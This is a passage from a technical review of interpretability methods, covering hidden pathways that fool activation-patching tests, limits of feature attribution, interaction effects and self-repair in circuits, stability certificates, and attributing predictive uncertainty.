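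The score is the lost lead divided by the typical lead on natural prompts. If "she" leads by 4 after the patch and trails by 1 after clamping, and the typical lead is 5, the score is 5/5, or 1. Movement in a null direction scores zero because it doesn't change any later activity.

The table gives the AUROCs for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijacked and distributed ones, which push individual units outside their natural range.

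| Model and task | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projecting first, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
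| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its natural value of zero amounts to switching the pathway off, the same operation Liu and Chen used to define a wrong-mechanism success. They describe these pathways as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are the harder test, which clamping individual neurons mostly fails.

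The last column shows results for a version that first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity, which can correct an unnatural combination. This helped considerably in five of the eight cases, but results remained near chance for pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Searches that find the planted route

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Perhaps the natural signal for verbs is strong enough in GPT-2 that DAS can succeed without relying mainly on those pathways.

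A restricted search excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the 32 directions in which natural states vary most. On the pronoun task, this search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with visible pathways, mostly by the planted route.

In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural later activity largely solved the problem for the ordinary search. On the pronoun task, the share of its successes that came mainly from visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve the problem for the restricted search. With the penalty, that search succeeded less often on the pronoun task, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still came from the visible pathways.

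Grant and colleagues had tried a different penalty, which pulls the patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values of the program's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, it also helped the learned subspace work on classes absent from training. However, the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious departures from natural states alike, and Liu and Chen's results show that a state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

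### How common hidden pathways are in unmodified models

Planted pathways show which tests work, but not how often similar pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and measured the share of successful patches that lost more than a typical natural lead. This share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B for whole-state patches, average differences and ordinary DAS.

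In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when it excluded only the DAS direction and one direction of natural variation. None of the 2,232 successes failed the clamping test. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on the verb task failed the test (49 of 154 with one direction of natural variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four), as did 12% to 14% on the pronoun task. The patched states were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural states than whole-state patches at the same place. The neurons responsible were ordinary active neurons pushed beyond their usual range. But the restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of verb examples, so the cases that failed the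 test are about 2% of all attempts, and they come from a search designed to avoid the natural signal. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamping itself.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against the kinds of pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from visible pathways, but at most 2.6% from in-range ones. If natural hidden pathways mostly involve unusual combinations of ordinary values, the test would miss nearly all of them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can't detect unusual activity in attention or at other positions.

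The low rates don't refute Makelov and colleagues' prediction either, because it concerned the internal units of MLPs. Liu and Chen patched the hidden state between blocks, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because they expect fewer misleading directions there. Together, the results are reassuring about standard patches to these hidden states on simple tasks, but much less so about subspaces found by optimisation inside an MLP, or after excluding the most natural candidates.

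### Which claims survive an unnatural state

Grant and colleagues emphasise that the same departure can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| This patch changes the answer in the contexts tested | Yes, by direct observation |
| This patch will work in other contexts | Only with tests in those contexts, because of dormant changes |
| This subspace can control the answer | Yes, even if the model never uses it that way |
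| Later layers ignore this direction | Yes, for the range tested, and testing it may require unnatural states |
| The model normally uses this subspace to reach its answer | No, unless the later computation is also natural |
| This layer stores the fact | No, since an edit can create a new route |

A claim about what the model normally uses needs evidence from several sources. Replacing the whole state at the same place gives a baseline that requires no training. If replacing the whole state has little effect but replacing a learned part of it has a large one, the researcher should suspect cancellation or a dormant pathway. Testing on new examples guards against a direction that only encodes one answer, and clamping later neurons can expose some hidden pathways. Passing the clamping test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron values.

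Uncertainty scores based on noise in hidden states have the same problem. They can still predict errors, but hidden pathways could produce some of the variation that researchers interpret as the model's uncertainty.

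## Whether measured effects predict the effects of other interventions

Patching a run or masking a photograph shows the effect of one intervention, but people usually want to know the effect of a different one. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help, but the lender's attribution may come from replacing the income entirely. An engineer who has switched off one attention head (one of a layer's units for bringing in information from earlier text) wants to know what switching off a second one would do. The measured effect may not predict the effect they want to know, even if every perturbed state is natural.

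### One score, opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attributions can be useless for questions about modest changes to an input. Their argument has five premises:

1. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a set range around its current value, for example whether it rises or falls.
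2. The attribution is *complete*: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
3. The attribution is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score is what its own function would get alone.
4. The baseline includes values outside the range in question.
5. The model class is rich. For each behaviour the user is considering, it contains every function that behaves that way inside the range and has two linear pieces outside it.

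Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

The conclusion applies to a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. The user's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, plus their lowest chance for any falling model, is at most 1, which is the total they would get by tossing a coin.

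A model with one feature shows why. The feature is currently 0, the user asks about values between −1 and 1, and the baseline is 2.

| Output between −1 and 1 | Output between 1 and 2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from −1 to 1 | Falls from 1 to −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Falls from 1 to −1 | Stays at −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stays at 0 | Falls from 0 to −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

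Completeness alone fixes the score at 0 − (−1) = 1 for all three models. We could give any of these models any score by choosing a different output at 2. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the class includes models that depend on only a single feature.

This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce networks like these. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients almost always did about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the tests there were about single pixels, which isn't what most people use image attributions for.

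The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer. It does cover very small changes, so Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail there too, but the plain gradient, which isn't a complete attribution, is reliable for changes that are small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover users who can run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an output change of 0.01 somewhere in a feature range of length 0.05. Any such change would make the output differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, so ten random test values would detect it with a probability of at least 89%. When ten features change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting such a change over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

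### Scores for groups of features

Other questions concern the removal of whole features, which is closer to what Shapley values describe, but one score per feature may still not predict the combined effect of removing several. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *insertion error*, which is the gap between the sum of the scores for a set of features and the change in output when we add those features to an empty input. The paper proves a lower bound on the total error over all possible sets, for functions that are the sum of two products with some features in common.

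The smallest such function is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, at the input (1, 1, 1). Adding features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3, raises the output to 1. Adding all three raises it to 2, and adding any other set leaves it at 0. The best possible scores are (0, 1, 0), and their errors still add up to 2.

You et al. find that the bound on total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of feature sets. With 30 features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 2,048 over about a billion sets, so the average error is tiny. Those scores would still be wrong about the sets that matter most, including the complete input. The paper also attributes the problem to correlated features, but in the theorem the problem comes from multiplication inside the function and does not depend on how often features occur together in the data.

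Scoring groups of features solves the problem. In the small example, we give the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} a score of 1 each, and count a group only when all its members are present. Every error is then zero. You et al. prove that $m$ groups are enough for any polynomial with $m$ terms, but $m$ can be large. The OR model is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so it needs three groups for two features, and a function of $d$ on-off features can need $2^d - 1$.

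Their own networks learn up to 20 groups for each input. An existing network makes a prediction from each group alone, and the output is a weighted sum of these predictions. The sum accounts exactly for the output on that input. But the weights depend on all the groups together, so removing one group can change the weights of the rest. The original scores therefore may not predict the new output.

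### What a stability certificate certifies

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove a narrower prediction in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They treat an explanation as a set of selected features and mask everything else. The explanation is stable if restoring any combination of masked features leaves the predicted class unchanged. For an image of 196 patches with 49 selected, checking every combination would take $2^{147}$ runs, so they certify a weaker property, that restoring any $r$ masked features leaves the class unchanged.

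To do this, they replace the classifier with a smoothed version that averages its predictions over random masks, each of which keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$. Restoring one feature can then change a class probability by at most $\lambda$, because it affects only the masks that keep it. If the top class leads the runner-up by $g$, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1/4$, even a completely confident prediction gives a radius of only 2. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and heavy smoothing reduces accuracy.

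In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) estimate stability by sampling, without changing the original classifier. They restore random sets of up to $r$ removed features and count how often the predicted class stays the same. By their formula, 738 samples are enough to estimate this *stability rate* to within five percentage points with 95% confidence for any classifier. For image classifiers, LIME and Shapley values selected feature sets with higher stability rates than gradient-based methods did. For a text classifier, the differences between methods were less clear.

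Jin and colleagues also describe a certificate for "hard" stability, meaning that no addition of up to $r$ features changes the class. If 59 random additions all preserve the class, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions change it. This is weaker than hard stability because it still allows some additions to change the class. In the example above, there are 529,544 ways to restore up to three patches, so the 5% bound allows more than 26,000 of them to change the class.

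Neither certificate shows that the network relied on the selected features when it processed the whole input. In the OR model at (1, 1), the explanations {1} and {2} are both perfectly stable. Every explanation is stable for a classifier that ignores its input. The masked image also doesn't have to have the same class as the original; Xue and colleagues treat this match as a separate condition. The certificates support predictions about restoring features to a masked input, but not about removing the selected features or changing their values.

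### Interactions hidden in a single patch

A component inside a network can also have different effects in different contexts. Noising measures its effect in the context of the clean prompt, and denoising in the context of the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

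The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is $-1$ for either input of the OR model and $+1$ for a logical AND.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. In the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has *name mover* heads that copy the right name to the output. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. Someone who ran only the second experiment would conclude that the head has little effect.

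The interaction is zero if the later layers add the effects of changing the component and changing everything else. Otherwise it depends on how much the activations of the component and of the rest of the network differ between the two prompts, and on the curvature of the later layers, so small edits to the prompt are safer. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, when the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

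Neither noising nor denoising ranked the heads satisfactorily. Noising lowered four heads that act much like name movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Denoising lowered nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position, leaving only one of them in the top 26. Restoring one of these heads alone has little effect because the heads that use its output are still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

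Components also interact when a researcher patches them together, and every pair, triple and larger set has its own interaction term. A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The published circuit for these sentences has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million interaction terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted.

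### Backups and counterweights

Much of this interaction comes from *self-repair*, in which other components appear to compensate for a removed one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight documented backup heads has an effect 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

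Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose a backup unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the main signal and is normally 1. The unit normally outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing, and a small change in $s$ doesn't change its output. A useless unit that always outputs 0 gives the same measurements. If we remove the main signal, the backup unit outputs 0.5 and the useless one still outputs 0.

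Their method therefore removes each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is when the main heads are absent. It identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the main ones, with similar damage to the model, gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the method finds backups for particular heads and not just heads that matter in any damaged model. Researchers must already know which heads are the main ones to use it.

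In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some components always oppose the main signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They say this explains self-repair, rather than a reaction to damage. They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to a *dose* $\lambda$, which is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They then measured what later components contributed to the verdict.

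For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution was linear in the dose $\lambda$, following $\text{own} + \gamma\lambda$. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 of these with negative slope $\gamma$ *counterweights*. For example, a component with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$ contributes −1 to the verdict at the normal dose of 1 and +0.5 at a dose of 0. A researcher who compared only those two points would conclude that a backup had switched on, but a real switch would bend the line, and this component's response is straight throughout. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but the response levelled off beyond −1.

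The dose also explains why different removal methods give different results. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to zero doesn't remove the signal in either case. On a true statement, this is a dose of −2, which moves the neuron well past its value for a false statement. On a false statement, this is a dose of +2, which strengthens the normal signal.

The evidence that counterweights explain all self-repair is thinner. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not be typical. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments on interaction effects, one so-called backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by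 0.24 once the name movers are gone, as a counterweight would. Three others have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two sources of self-repair in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed, self-repair amounted to 0.97 logits. Increased contributions from other components accounted for 0.51 logits, and the rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer but now suppressed it less. This split doesn't settle the argument, because a component in the first group could also be responding linearly. For prediction, the shape of the response matters more than what it is called. A few interventions of moderate strength can reveal a linear response, but a backup with a threshold may not respond until the main signal is gone.

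### Searching for sets of components

If effects depend on context, a search for a circuit could score sets of components instead of single ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit.

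The equivalent in a network is to patch some components while holding selected later ones, the *witnesses*, at their original values. In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gives the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With witnesses held fixed, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These scores better match what happens in the intact model.

Trying every set is impossible, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which heads to include. It patches randomly drawn sets, raises the chance of drawing heads from sets with large effects, and gradually shrinks the sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on five tasks in each of three models:

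| Method | Damage from removing the circuit | Performance of the circuit alone | Damage after subtracting harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The first row is the fairer comparison, and it barely differs from the third. The gain in speed on a large model is clearer. For Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, whereas patching every head took 97 minutes.

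Holding witnesses fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the last one in Qwen3. The tests in the table let every other component recompute, so they measure what happens when backups can compensate. The name movers may produce the behaviour in the intact model, but removing them still doesn't stop it. A ranking can therefore be right about which components produce the behaviour in the intact model and wrong about the effect of removing them, or the reverse.

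### Two mechanisms that agree on every single patch

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show exactly what patching one component at a time can miss. Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number describes each output. When we patch A, B recomputes as $b = ma + c$. When we patch B, A stays at its clean value $a_0$. Now take any mechanism and add the term

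$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The second factor is zero when we patch only A, and the first is zero when we patch only B. The original mechanism and its rival therefore give the same result whenever we patch A or B alone, however many such patches we run.

For example, let the clean values be $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let B recompute $b$ as $2a$. The first mechanism outputs $a + b$, and the second outputs $a + b + (a-1)(b-2a)$.

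| Intervention | $(a, b)$ | First mechanism | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 3, B recomputes | (3, 6) | 9 | 9 |
| Set B to 5 | (1, 5) | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 3, hold B at 2 | (3, 2) | 5 | −3 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 5 | (3, 5) | 8 | 6 |

Changing B from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the output in both mechanisms if A is at its clean value. If A is 3, the same change still adds 3 in the first mechanism but adds 9 in the second.

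The problem grows with the number of components. If the possible mechanisms are cubic polynomials and the connections are linear, single patches leave 3 of the 10 independent terms undetermined for two components and 40 of 56 for five.

Real connections are rarely linear, which limits which terms can stay hidden. Kadu and colleagues prove that the simplest hidden term has degree five if the connection is a normalisation step, and that no polynomial term can hide if it is a softmax. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching one component at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms, but often only weakly. In 171 of the runs, the product term was over ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both components than when they patched one. Random terms sometimes came close to this tenfold difference, so they also compared the product term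 with 200 random terms in each run. It exceeded at least 95% of them in 180 runs. These figures measure how visible such an interaction would be, not whether the networks have one.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

The last two rows of the table are the runs that single patching leaves out. With them, we can calculate how much B's effect changes when A changes:

$$T = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0$$

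Here $Y_0$ is the clean output, $Y_A$ the output with A changed and B held fixed, $Y_B$ the output with only B changed, and $Y_{AB}$ the output with both changed. In the example, $T$ is 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 for the first mechanism and 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6 for the rival.

Kadu and colleagues measured $T$ in GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence. A was one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by a root mean square of only 2.62% of its typical size over 256 combinations of values. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. On 24 new prompts, the changes again stayed below the limits the researchers had set in advance. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

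This supports adding the two heads' outputs, but it doesn't test the route by which A is supposed to matter. In the published account, A changes where the name mover attends, which changes its output. Kadu and colleagues blocked that route by setting the name mover's output by hand. When later heads are recomputed, interactions in this circuit can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one of the steering heads halved the effects of two later heads that favour the wrong name, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41.

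Single patches can't replace the missing runs, even with a flexible model to extrapolate from them. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the results of patching one component at a time and used it to predict $T$. The polynomial's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

### The additional runs a claim requires

To claim that B's effect will stay the same after a change to A, a researcher has to run the two missing combinations: A changed with B held fixed, and both changed together. A further run, in which A is changed and B recomputes, shows how much of A's effect passes through B. These runs should use the values the claim is about, and ideally some intermediate values, since a response can be linear over the natural range and level off outside it.

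Testing one pair of components takes little compute. Testing all 325 pairs of the 26 heads in the published circuit is still feasible, but testing all the larger sets is not. Patching each component in both directions is a reasonable first screen, because a large gap between the two effects means that the component depends on its context. The gap doesn't identify what it depends on, and a small gap can hide interactions that cancel. A claim that a component is unnecessary also requires removing the components that do the same job and then testing it again.

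For input features, the equivalent is to run the model on the changed input. Answering the applicant's question about a higher income means running the model on an application with that income, and with both new figures if two would change together. When there are too many combinations to try, random sampling can estimate how often a prediction fails, provided the samples resemble the changes people will make.

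## Explaining where uncertainty comes from

Most of the experiments so far measured how an intervention changes a model's prediction, but it can also change the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty attribution divides an uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy, among the input features. The features that make a model unsure may not be the ones that support its prediction. Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats, and a photograph shows an animal with a long snout, which adds 3 to the log-odds of "dog", and pointed ears, which subtract 2. The log-odds are then 1, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. Suppose also that hiding a feature only removes its contribution. The snout is the reason for the prediction, but the ears are the main source of uncertainty, because hiding them raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.19 nats. Hiding the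 snout instead also lowers the entropy, to 0.37 nats, because the classifier becomes fairly confident that the animal is a cat.

A feature can also drive both the prediction and the uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts house prices mainly from size. For an exceptionally large house, size is still the main reason for the predicted price, but it also makes the prediction uncertain, because the training data contained few such houses.

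Uncertainty about an attribution is different from uncertainty about a prediction. Suppose two equally good networks both give the same photograph log-odds of 1, but one computes this as 4 − 3 and the other as 2 − 1. Their predictions are the same, but each feature's contribution depends on which network is used.

### Counterfactual inputs with lower uncertainty

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an input into a short code $z$ and reconstructs the input from it. If $g(z)$ is the reconstruction and $x_0$ the original input, CLUE minimises

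$$H\big(y \mid g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\|g(z) - x_0\|_1$$

The search starts from the code of the original input and adjusts it by gradient descent for at most 35 steps. The explanation is the set of features that differ between the final reconstruction and the original.

Searching over codes keeps the altered input realistic. When Antorán and colleagues directly changed the pixels of a handwritten digit in the direction that lowered entropy fastest, the model became confident about what looked like noise. CLUE, which searches over codes, redrew the lower part of the digit instead.

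The main version of CLUE allows the predicted class to change, so for the dog photograph it could remove either the ears or the snout. A single counterfactual can therefore miss part of the explanation. *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces a set of different counterfactuals near the original, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that summarises counterfactuals over many inputs.

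The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. Antorán and colleagues found that simply reconstructing uncertain digits with a weak autoencoder lowered their entropy substantially. The differences then highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not those details had made the classifier unsure. Larger autoencoders reduced this problem.

The test of CLUE used artificial data from a separate generative model, which was trained on real data and treated as the true source. With a classifier trained on the artificial data, it was possible to check whether a counterfactual lowered the true ambiguity or only exploited a weakness in the classifier. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. A method that masks features scored 0.38 and 0.50, and a single gradient step scored 0.66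 and 0.68. However, CLUE scored best outright in only four of ten comparisons, and the masking method did better on a dataset with four features. The test also measures agreement with the data, so an explanation that correctly exposed a flaw in the classifier would score badly.

A user study came closer to testing faithfulness. Participants saw one example the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain example, 62% when it was a random example, and 53% when it came from a gradient step. Although each group had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, CLUE's advantage was large.

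### Integrating the gradient of entropy

Integrated gradients can explain entropy as easily as a class probability. Starting from a baseline $x^0$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores add up to $H(x) - H(x^0)$. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, show a photograph from a dogs-and-cats dataset in which this method highlighted a leash and a human hand. The explanation is plausible, but they report that the plain method generally did poorly on quantitative tests.

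One problem is the baseline. In the dog example, a baseline image with neither feature has even odds and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Integrating from that baseline gives the snout a score of −0.33 and the ears +0.22, which add up to −0.11. These scores explain why the prediction is *less* uncertain for the photograph than for the baseline, but the user wanted to know why it is uncertain at all.

Perez and colleagues therefore start from a generated image that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. Blending a photograph with a black image produces intermediate images unlike anything in the training data, so they also change the path, moving in a straight line between the autoencoder codes of the generated and original images and decoding each point. They add a short straight path from the reconstruction to the original to correct for reconstruction errors. With the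 same kind of baseline, straight paths through pixel space also worked fairly well for simple grey images, but less well for faces.

Changing the autoencoder made little difference to performance, unlike with CLUE. This may be because both ends of the main path are reconstructions, so details that the autoencoder can't reproduce affect only the final correction.

The choice of method and baseline changes the scores for the dog photograph considerably:

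| Method | Snout | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one feature at a time | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank image | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients from the same animal without pointed ears | 0 | 0.39 |
| Shapley values with a blank baseline | −0.14 | 0.03 |

All four score the ears higher than the snout, but they differ on whether the snout raises the uncertainty, lowers it or has no effect.

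### Shapley values of entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which one feature determines the prediction and another determines its uncertainty. Two independent features, $X$ and $Z$, are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so ordinary Shapley values give $X$ all the credit, although $Z$ alone determines how reliable the prediction is.

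They replace the prediction with an entropy, and there are two ways to do this:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, x_S\big]$$

The first is the uncertainty given only the features in $S$. The second is the model's entropy given all the features, averaged over the possible values of those outside $S$.

In the example, the second version gives $X$ a score of zero and $Z$ a score of $1 + \log z$. This is −1.30 nats when $z = 0.1$ and +0.89 when $z = 0.9$, so a positive score means the feature makes this case more uncertain than average. The first version gives $X$ a negative score too, since knowing $X$ narrows the range of likely outcomes. The second version better fits the question of why the model's prediction is uncertain for this input, because the model already receives $X$ as input. It is also easier to compute, because it needs only the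 model's ordinary output distribution, whereas the first version needs the distribution of $Y$ for every subset of features. With an ensemble, Watson and colleagues can use the aleatoric or epistemic part of the entropy as the target instead.

A forecast or a piece of text has many outputs, and their uncertainties can be related. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, define three levels of attribution for an ordered output $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$:

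- **Marginal:** the entropy of each $Y_t$ separately.
- **Sequential:** the entropy of each $Y_t$ given the earlier outputs.
- **Joint:** the entropy of the whole sequence.

A feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores, by the chain rule for entropy. Its marginal scores can add up to a different total because they leave out dependence between outputs.

Suppose a model forecasts the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. Both forecasts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a weather feature that is present half the time raises their correlation from 0 to 0.8. The feature's marginal scores are both zero. When it is present, its joint score is −0.26 nats, because the second temperature is easier to predict once the first is known. The sequential scores assign all of this to the second forecast, but they would assign it to the first if we reversed the order. Koenen and colleagues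 demonstrate the method on forecasting models, but it would also apply to a language model's tokens, which have a natural order.

### Covariance across an ensemble

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They explain each member's prediction with an ordinary attribution method and compute the covariance of the scores across members:

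$$R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m\big(e_{m,i},\, e_{m,j}\big)$$

where $e_{m,i}$ is the score of feature $i$ in member $m$. If each member's scores add up to its output, all the entries of $R$ add up to the variance of the outputs. This follows from the rule for the variance of a sum.

Consider two ensembles of two networks each:

| | Scores for snout and ears | Outputs | Variance of outputs | Diagonal of $R$ | Each off-diagonal entry |
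|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | (3, −1) and (3, −3) | 2 and 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second ensemble | (4, −3) and (2, −1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | −1 |

In the first ensemble, the networks disagree only about the ears, so the ears receive all the variance. The second ensemble contains the two networks from the start of this section. Their disagreements about the features cancel, so the variance of the predictions is zero. The diagonal still gives each feature a score of 1, so here it measures uncertainty about the attribution. Both networks also give "dog" a probability of only 0.73, and this method can't explain this shared uncertainty because it explains only disagreement between members.

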